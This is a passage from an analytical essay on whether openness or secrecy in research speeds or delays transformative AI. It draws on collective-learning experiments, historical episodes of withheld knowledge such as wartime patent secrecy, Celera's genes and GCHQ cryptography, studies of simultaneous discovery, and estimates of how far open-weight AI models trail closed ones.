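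Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method but took longer to do so. Sharing therefore makes transformative AI arrive sooner in most cases but can delay it a long time in a few.

The effect is much weaker when there is more evidence. If a hundred researchers share their results instead of ten, the chance that they all abandon the new method falls below 2%. Early disappointment is more dangerous for an idea that only a few people have tested or whose benefits are hard to tell from noise.

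### Two laboratory experiments with opposite results

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that sharing can prevent a discovery. They asked 144 students, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 tries at combining three ingredients. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients that made better remedies possible.

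The new ingredients formed two separate paths, A and B. A player could follow either path up to its third ingredient, but needed the third ingredient from both to go further. In half the groups, all six players could see everyone's results after each try. In the others, players worked in pairs. Each pair was cut off from the rest of the group for the first 36 tries, and then players took turns visiting other pairs.

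Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both third ingredients and went on to combine them, but none of the 12 fully connected groups found both. The fully connected groups were ahead at first because a good discovery spread quickly. But once everyone was on path A, a player who tried path B had to start again with remedies that scored much worse than the group's current one. The fully connected groups stopped improving after an average of 35 tries.

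Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. Groups of 16 players searched a hidden map for the spot with the highest payoff. Each player could see where three others had searched and what they had earned. News of a good spot could reach everyone in fewer steps in some networks than in others. Groups did better when news travelled faster, even though the map had lesser peaks where a group could get stuck.

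Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. On the map, a player could jump to any point in a single move, so a group that had settled on a lower peak could still find the highest one by chance. In the remedy task, only those who had already gone a long way down both paths could reach the best remedies. By the time a connected group needed path B, none of its members had continued developing it.

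People have some reason to copy too much. Mason (2011) described a similar game, played on a hidden map, in which individual players earned more by copying others' solutions, although the group did better when people explored.

### What decides whether sharing narrows the search

Whether an open field can correct a bad choice of approach probably depends most on how hard it is to switch. The field can correct the choice if a new approach can compete with the current one almost immediately. But researchers who can see the leading approach have little reason to start on a new one that would need years of refinement first.

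The difficulty of the problem matters in a similar way. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* compared people who each improved on the last person's solution with groups who worked separately and were judged by their best result. Building on earlier work did better when small improvements led steadily towards the best solution, but working separately did better when there were many local optima.

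*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* shows that how people use what they see also affects whether well-connected or poorly connected groups do better on the same kind of problem. Well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, while less connected groups did better when members copied the best performer, according to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of that work. Half the entries in the MathWorks contests were close copies of the leader, so copying the best performer may be common where scores are public.

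However, researchers can do more with a published idea than copy it. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models group problem solving in which two people can also work together to find solutions that neither would have found alone. In the model, sparse networks led to better results when members mostly copied, and dense networks did when they mostly collaborated. If members collaborated for at least one of ten rounds before they started to copy, a fully connected group beat one in which people were linked in a line.

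Something similar seems to happen in real contests. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) found that most progress in online programming contests came from people who switched between copying and innovating. People who always copied or always innovated contributed less.

The problem also affects skilled professionals. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. Groups whose networks spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions. Participants changed their solution only when they saw a better one, so a whole group could easily get stuck.

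Information still spread through the slower networks in these experiments, so none of them was equivalent to a set of sealed labs. In Derex and Boyd's task, pairs kept permanently separate could never have combined their discoveries with those of other pairs. In a later model, from *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), an intermediate degree of separation works best. Closed labs whose ideas leak after a year or two might be closer to that than a fully open or fully secret field would be.

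AI research has some features of both laboratory tasks. Developers refine their current designs for years, so a new design may start well behind. But researchers abandoned LSTMs for Transformers after spending two decades improving LSTMs and publishing most of that work. The Transformer also borrowed attention from translation systems, so an open field kept enough variety to combine separate lines of work at least once. Thousands of researchers with different employers, tastes and funding are much less likely to converge completely than six students who see each other's results every 30 seconds.

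### Has computer science narrowed?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing across the whole field of computer science, using 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they picked out the most distinctive words in every abstract and measured how unevenly the field used them. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few words account for nearly all the uses.

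The coefficient hardly changed until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Citations also became more concentrated. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of researchers' 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory were into AI.

Lu and colleagues argue that a big breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that researchers would have combined into the next one. To test this, they counted each noun that appeared regularly in abstracts as an idea. The number of ideas in use grew after each breakthrough and later fell, more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom. They see early signs of the same pattern after large language models arrived, but consider the data since 2022 too thin to be sure.

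This shows that attention can narrow across a very large field, but not that openness caused it, because the study does not compare periods or groups that shared more with ones that shared less. Computer scientists had published freely for decades before 2017, and the measure stayed flat even through the start of the deep-learning boom, so publication alone doesn't seem to be enough to narrow a field. The success of one design may be enough, since it attracts money, jobs and students. A company could have kept the Transformer secret and still drawn researchers into AI by selling impressive products, although outsiders would have had to find their own way to build them.

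The measure also covers only published work, so if closed labs are trying unusual approaches in private, the field as a whole may be more varied than its papers. A narrower vocabulary does not necessarily slow progress, either. Researchers may concentrate on one approach because it works better than the others, in which case spreading out would delay the next advance.

No study estimates the chance that sharing will send AI research down the wrong path, but the fixed-rate model gives the chance that would cancel the time sharing saves. In the earlier example with five sequential ideas and one find a year, sharing saved about two and a half years compared with two equal sealed labs. A one-in-four chance that sharing causes a ten-year detour would cancel that saving if closed labs were sure to avoid the detour. If ideas leaked within six months anyway, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. The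 chance would have to be higher if closed labs were likely to take the same detour, which they might well do if they hire from the same universities and watch each other's products.

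## Historical episodes in which knowledge was withheld or released

Contests show the effects of sharing over a few weeks. Wars, laws and business deals have sometimes cut researchers off from each other's results for years, or suddenly given them access. Economists treat these episodes as natural experiments and compare the affected research with similar unaffected research.

### American patents in the Second World War

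In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order an invention kept secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The inventor got no patent while the order lasted and, from 1941, could go to prison for telling anyone. The office issued about 11,000 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. In the peak year, it issued orders for about 60% of applications in radar and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

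A patent application filed in 1940 could stay secret for years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the secret ones tended to cover more important inventions. Gross instead compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, then checked whether the gap differed between early and late filings. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940, but had no clear effect on the wait for one filed in 1945.

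Across all patents, longer secrecy had no measurable effect on whether any later patent cited the invention. But it made a citation less likely for inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Relative to comparable patents, their secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by 1979 than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer. About 86% of patents were cited at least once, so this is an increase of nearly 15%. Contractors could ask for permission to show a secret invention to trusted people, which may be why longer secrecy did not affect citations to their patents.

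The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later patents cited both groups about equally often. Inventors therefore seem to have caught up once they could read the secret patents, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work without permanently preventing it. The evidence for the first few years is thin, though, because American patents did not list citations until 1947.

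The orders also affected what firms worked on. Gross estimates that firms whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret were 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than firms with almost no orders there. Small firms reacted most strongly. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10% of the terms from other patents.

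These effects on firms are a poor guide to the effects of voluntary secrecy, because the orders took away the patent and often the chance to sell the invention, whereas an AI company that hides a training method can still sell the model. Gross also could not tell whether invention fell overall, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

### Scientists cut off from enemy research

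The First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists kept their German colleagues out of most international conferences in a boycott that officially ended in 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals and found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% during the First World War. Scientists went on citing enemy research from before the war as usual, which suggests that they mostly didn't know about the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it out of hostility.

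To see how this affected output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the enemy camp's best research with fields that had relied on their own country's. Of American biochemists' citations to top research, 32% had gone to the enemy camp, mostly to Germany. The share for American biologists was only 6%. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists.

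The loss was greatest for the most important work. Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's annual chance of publishing work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination fell from about one in a thousand to almost zero. This estimate is much less certain than the one for ordinary papers because so few papers reach that level.

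Other wartime disruptions to science probably do not explain the result. The effect remained after Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same camp, left out chemists because many of them worked on weapons, and checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unusual numbers of deaths.

The affected scientists had not recovered their relative output by 1930, although German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly in 1927 as before the war. In the fixed-rate model, a lab works as fast as any other as soon as it receives the idea it was missing. But the scientists may also have lost contacts, students and practical skills that they could not regain by reading old journals. If so, a long period of secrecy could slow research more than the model predicts.

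There is also little sign that isolation helped by making research more varied. Paper titles from the two camps did become less alike, as one would expect if the camps were trying different things. But the scientists who lost the most access introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of those terms went on to appear in American patents.

### Genes held by Celera

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, required its laboratories to post each new sequence online within 24 hours. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the genome faster. It released a draft in 2001, but companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene again, and by 2003 the project had done this for every gene.

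Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera held for up to two years. By 2009, an average of 1.2 papers had linked each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public project had deliberately targeted medically important genes first. After allowing for this in several ways, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

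The most useful comparison for timing is among Celera's own genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and nothing known about the genes beforehand predicted which would come first. Researchers soon published about equally often on both groups, but the share of genes with a known link to some trait remained lower in the later group. The data were consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research, though the estimates are not precise enough to rule out a somewhat smaller or larger loss. A one-year loss fits the earlier calculation that a leak after a given lag delays the next idea by at most that lag.

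Anyone could look at Celera's sequences, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. Even so, drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to data they knew would be free within two years. Williams quotes Celera's head, Craig Venter, as saying the companies "didn't want to wait for it".

The 20% to 30% figure also leaves out any benefit from Celera's competition with the public project. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If they were right, competition from a company that restricted its results made the whole genome available two years sooner, while the restrictions temporarily slowed research on about 6% of genes. The prospect of restricting access may also have persuaded investors to fund Celera, which is the effect Schumpeter and Arrow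 described.

### Releasing mice and patent applications

DuPont held patents on two ways of genetically engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use such mice needed expensive licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the company agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to replace these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Nothing changed for mice made by a third method, knock-out, so they serve as a comparison.

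Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, found that the agreements brought in new researchers and led to more varied work. They tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 kinds of mice (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). Most of the additional citations to papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice came from people who had not cited them before, and the new work introduced more topics. Williams reports that in a 2008 version of the study, citations rose 20% to 40% relative to papers on unaffected mice.

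In some laboratory experiments, people who could see each other's work all settled on the same approach. The mouse agreements instead led researchers to try more varied approaches. Without them, an established laboratory with a licence could continue its existing work, but an outsider would not pay a large fee to test an idea that would probably fail. Cheap access matters most for ideas that seem unlikely to work, and some key ideas may seem that way at first.

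The agreements did not reduce the number of new engineered mice. This is only weak evidence against the worry that openness discourages investment, because academic scientists rarely depend on selling their mice and DuPont could still charge companies.

A change in American patent law is a better test of how publication affects companies. Before late 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent. It had to publish most later applications 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared the affected patents with European patents on the same inventions, which were published under unchanged rules. The law brought publication forward by about two years, and American patents then received more and earlier citations. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that less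 of their work duplicated someone else's.

Hegde and colleagues found that listed firms whose fields had previously had longer publication delays increased their research spending more after the change, by 4% for each standard deviation of delay. But these firms could still patent what they disclosed. An AI company that publishes a training method without patenting it gives rivals both the knowledge of how it works and the right to use it.

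### How long secrets lasted

Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases of outsiders independently discovering ideas that others had kept secret, because intelligence agencies and companies later revealed what they had known and when.

In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This idea, now called *public-key cryptography*, protects much of the traffic on the internet. Ellis had no practical way to do it, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973 that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997.

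By 1974, IBM researchers knew of a method of breaking codes called *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and learns about the key from how the encrypted versions differ. They designed a cipher to resist it, and that cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977. After talking to the US National Security Agency, IBM kept the method secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher, described these events in 1994.

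| Idea | Found in secret | Public rediscovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

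Of the secrets in these episodes, the reasons for the Data Encryption Standard's design stayed hidden the longest, even though outsiders had the most evidence to work from. Anyone could read how the standard worked, and many people studied it closely, partly because they suspected the government of hiding a weakness in it. Rivals who can only use an AI company's model have even less information, because they cannot see its design.

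The history of public-key cryptography also suggests that publishing an intermediate step can speed up the next one. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's principle to Cocks's method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in November 1976, and by April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had found essentially the same method as Cocks. Many more people could work on the problem once it was public. But this is one case, and luck may explain much of the difference. Cocks reportedly needed only one evening, so GCHQ might have had the method years earlier if the right person had heard of the problem.

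If GCHQ had published in 1970, the public might have had a practical method of public-key encryption several years before 1977. It is hard to say how many years earlier, since few people outside government worked on cryptography in 1970 and computers were too slow to make much use of it.

Four gaps are too few for a reliable average, and it isn't clear whether the average is too high or too low. Secrets that outsiders found within weeks rarely become famous, which biases the average upward, but the sample also excludes secrets that nobody has found or revealed, which biases it downward.

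### Simultaneous discovery

Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, somebody will make the discovery, and usually more than one person would if they had the chance. In his view, many discoveries have only one discoverer because the others heard the news and stopped. With Elinor Barber, Merton studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had four or more.

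If Merton is right, one group's silence does not matter much, because someone else will soon find what it is hiding. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a Poisson model that makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of finding an idea within a decade. On average one of them finds it. In general, if an idea has an average of μ independent discoverers in some period, and each potential discoverer has only a small chance, then

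P(exactly *j* people find it) = e^(−μ) μ^*j* / *j*!

As in the fixed-rate model, the chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − e^(−μ).

Now suppose that ten of the 100 researchers belong to a group that never publishes. The other 90 find the idea within the decade with probability 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, compared with 63% for all 100. This difference of four percentage points is an average that includes the cases in which the group has found nothing to withhold. If the group has found the idea, publishing it raises the chance that it becomes public within the decade from 59% to 100%.

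| Average number of discoverers, μ | Chance of rediscovery, secretive group has 10% of the field | Secretive group has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 22% |
| 1 | 59% | 39% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% |

If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, the same numbers also give a waiting time. If μ is 1 per decade and half the field is in the secretive group, outsiders take 20 years on average to rediscover the idea. If μ is 3, they take just under seven. Secrecy therefore affects timing most when a large group withholds an unusual idea.

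Simonton tried to estimate μ, the average number of people who independently make each possible discovery, from a list of 579 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Two people had made 449 of them, three had made 104 and four had made 18. A Poisson distribution with μ of about 0.8 closely matches these counts, predicting 435, 116 and 23. It also predicts that nobody would have made 45% of possible discoveries in the period. This makes discovery largely a matter of chance, which is much less comforting than Merton's view.

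The estimate is uncertain because nobody can count the discoveries that no one made. Simonton's μ comes from comparing discoveries made independently by two people with those made by three, and assuming that the same curve describes cases with one discoverer or none. Merton pointed out that publication also lowers the count, since it stops others from making the same discovery later. If others instead kept making the discovery at a constant rate until news of the first reached them, Simonton's counts would imply about half a further discovery on average before the news arrived. Rediscovering a secret would then take about twice as long as news normally took to spread. If news took a year or two, rediscovery would take two to four years, similar to the shorter gaps at GCHQ.

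An average μ also doesn't show how much ideas differ. Suppose half of all ideas have a μ of 0.1 and the other half 1.5, for an average of 0.8. A small group is about 15 times as likely to find one of the easier ideas as one of the harder ones, so most of its secrets are ideas that others would find too. The chance that a secret has another discoverer in the same period is then 73%, compared with 55% if every idea had a μ of 0.8. But outsiders find the easier ideas sooner, so if they keep searching at the same rate for three such periods, about four-fifths of the secrets they still haven't found will be harder ones.

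Historians have questioned whether the people on lists of simultaneous discoveries found the same thing. Thomas Kuhn (1959) examined the dozen scientists who usually share credit for the conservation of energy and concluded that no two of them had said the same thing. They looked like co-discoverers only to later readers, who knew how their ideas fitted together. If many simultaneous discoveries are like this, the lists exaggerate how easily one group could arrive independently at another's exact idea. However, several partial versions of an idea may be enough for later researchers to build on.

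The lists also favour famous discoveries, and many people work on famous problems. Hagstrom's survey found a low risk of being scooped, which suggests that ordinary projects overlap much less. Important discoveries are probably the better guide to key ideas in AI, because the large labs are working on the same problems.

### How far the effects carry over to AI

Most of these studies measure follow-on work, such as papers, citations and diagnostic tests, and none measures how much sooner or later a field reached a distant goal. How a change in follow-on work affects that timing depends on what the researchers did instead. If an idea needs a fixed amount of work and restrictions reduce the work done on it each year by 25%, it takes a third longer to develop. If the researchers switch to something just as useful, the field may lose no time. A scientist who avoided one of Celera's genes could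 study another, but a key idea has no substitute, so secrecy about one could cause more delay than expected from the average effect.

The restrictions also differed in kind. Celera and DuPont let researchers see what the companies had but limited its use. The wartime orders threatened inventors with prison. AI companies hide their methods by choice, and their employees talk to friends and change jobs, so their secrets may leak faster than wartime patents did. But a rival has no equivalent of DuPont's one-page form and can't wait for the restriction to expire.

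The effect of openness also depends on how much it costs to use what is published. A biologist with an ordinary laboratory could use a new mouse as soon as it arrived, but many ideas about training large AI models are useful only to someone with enough computers to test them. Publishing such an idea might help five companies instead of thousands of laboratories. Openness would then bring in fewer newcomers than it did in the mouse study, although those few companies may be the ones most likely to build transformative AI.

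AI also moves faster than the older sciences. Ho and others' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that training becomes about six times as efficient every two years. A lab two years behind on every idea would therefore need about six times as much computation to match the leader. A two-year delay in releasing an old patent or a gene sequence rarely put anyone that far behind. But the same pace makes an AI secret less likely to last two years, because so many people are looking for the next improvement.

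## What AI developers withhold and how fast ideas spread anyway

How long secrecy delays transformative AI depends on what developers withhold from each other and for how long. Leading American companies have withheld much more since 2023 than before. Rivals have still tended to match new capabilities within about a year, though it is often unclear whether they obtained the same ideas or found others that worked as well.

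### What developers stopped publishing

In 2017, when Bostrom described large AI companies as open with their research, a single paper could already help a competitor a great deal. Google researchers published the Transformer that June, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the same architecture.

The number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of how much it shares. In the 2010–2023 data behind *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), Microsoft has 14,550 works with an average of 23 citations each, while OpenAI has 163 with an average of 125. If OpenAI had withheld its ten most useful papers, the field's total number of papers would hardly have changed.

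Developers withheld code and trained models before they withheld methods. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. Their developers almost always published each model's design and its *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. But they kept the training code private for five of the nine models and released all the training data for only one. Cottier thought companies described their methods mainly to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who like their work to be reproducible.

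OpenAI broke with this practice when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report gave the model's test results but left out its size, design, training data, training method and compute, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. In early 2023, Google also began letting its researchers publish findings only after the company had had a chance to use them in products, partly because it suspected that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

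By 2025 Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic and requiring several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine DeepMind "putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also say the company held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

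The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their accounts do not show how many papers DeepMind's restrictions affected. A rival that relied entirely on an embargoed paper would get the idea six months late and then have to test it. The embargo helps Google only if rivals would not learn the idea sooner another way, so DeepMind presumably expects at least some of its ideas to stay secret for months.

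Companies also disclose less about their finished models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets (summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A company can therefore let outsiders test its systems and still limit what rivals learn from the results.

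Counts of papers or citations don't measure this change well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, but nobody outside the companies can count the papers they wrote and withheld. A study that programmers discussed online in July 2026 ranked OpenAI first for total citations among AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion. However, total citations favour older papers, and OpenAI published many of its best-known papers before it became secretive.

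A company's reasons for publishing also weaken as it succeeds. Once it can hire almost anyone it wants, publishing another paper may do little except show competitors what works.

### What Chinese developers publish

China produces more AI papers and receives more citations than any other country. It had 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. These national totals do not separate companies from universities.

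Several Chinese companies also release the weights of their best models, often with a detailed account of how they trained them. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published a paper describing its training method and two approaches that had not worked. Open developers disclose less about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

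Sharing between the two countries is therefore lopsided. American labs can read Chinese papers and experiment on Chinese models, but Chinese labs can read little about how the leading American models work. In the fixed-rate model, one-sided sharing recovers part of the time lost to secrecy. Suppose two equal labs need five sequential ideas and would together find one a year if they shared. The expected time until a lab has all five is 5 years if both publish and about 7.5 years if neither does. If only one publishes, it is about 6.6 years, because the closed lab never has to rediscover what the open lab found first.

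### Copies of GPT-3

Cottier also estimated how much the withheld information slowed people who wanted to copy GPT-3, and gave 90% intervals for the estimates. Two of the copies were GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model built by the volunteer group EleutherAI, and Meta's OPT-175B.

| Information | Developer | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
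| Training code, withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training data and the code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Hyperparameters, published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements about what would otherwise have happened, and they are small compared with the time it took to build the copies. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of whom worked well short of full-time, spent about 14 months on their code, so having OpenAI's code would have saved roughly a seventh of that time. Meta's engineers finished their model in 78 days, including 33 days of training.

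Meta released OPT-175B two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta could build the model in 11 weeks, so OpenAI's secrecy clearly did not cause the delay. Cottier thought the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train very large models, and that the ability to discover new algorithms mattered less.

The largest developers had even less to gain from the code. Google and DeepMind had already written their own, so new techniques would have been more useful to them. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model came out would speed up the top developers' next models by no more than a month.

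### How long rivals took to match o1

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of secrecy about ideas, because it involved a new way of training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and released a preview on 12 September 2024. The company showed that accuracy improved with more training and more time spent reasoning, but withheld the details of the method, the training data and most of the model's reasoning.

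*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents an academic group's first month of trying to work out how OpenAI built its o1 model. The group did not expect to match o1. Its main idea was to train a model on whole attempts at a problem, including wrong turns and corrections, instead of only the direct route to the answer. Training on 327 such examples improved a small model's score on a set of maths problems by about 8 percentage points more than conventional training did. The group had found a useful technique within weeks, but it could not check whether OpenAI used it.

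The group also worked on a model that scored each reasoning step and on trees of possible solutions. DeepSeek later reported that similar approaches had brought it little success, while rewarding correct final answers worked well. One lab's failure does not prove an approach useless, but other groups could have tried the simpler method first if DeepSeek's results had been available in September. Akcigit and Liu expected hidden dead ends to cause this kind of waste.

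DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed its own. The full R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched several benchmark scores that o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier.

The lag looks longer if it is measured from the first news reports about OpenAI's work. In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. DeepSeek's preview came a year after the first reports. But DeepSeek must also have had a working method for some time before its preview. Release dates give the right diffusion lag only if both companies wait equally long between making an idea work and releasing a model that uses it. A leader with no close competitor can wait longer than a follower, and if it does, release dates make the lag look too short.

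### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Nobody publishes regular measurements of how quickly ideas spread between labs. The nearest substitute is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, usually measured as the time open-weight models take to reach the same score.

Analysts differ mainly in which scores they use. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla uses data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of tasks models can complete half the time. For cybersecurity, Barry gives estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports estimates from Britain's AI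 safety institute. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives figures for individual models.

| Source | Date of estimate | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | First half of 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
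| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The gap was larger in a 2026 analysis that separated public benchmarks from ones whose questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions or very similar ones. Closed labs also get more feedback from business customers, so the gap on real work could be larger still.

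That analysis could overstate the gap. The testers often ran open-weight models through outside companies to keep the private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Testers also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

The sources disagree about whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and the first half of 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. But in Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

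Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because old benchmarks are too easy to show differences between the best models and new ones are too hard to show differences between older models.

Converting scores into months also adds uncertainty. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take more than six months. The two figures can differ because scores jump when new models are released and progress is faster in some periods.

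A four-month gap measures how long ago closed models had the scores that open-weight models have now. It doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same score GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

### Why the gap is only a proxy for the diffusion lag

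The gap between open-weight and closed models reflects both the time it takes to get an idea and the time it takes to get enough compute to use it. Suppose the leaders quadruple their training compute every year, and better methods make each unit of compute 2.5 times as effective over the same period. Their models then improve as if compute were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. A rival with the same ideas but half the compute would be 3.6 months behind. That delay would account for nearly all the gap on Epoch AI's index even if the leaders had no secrets.

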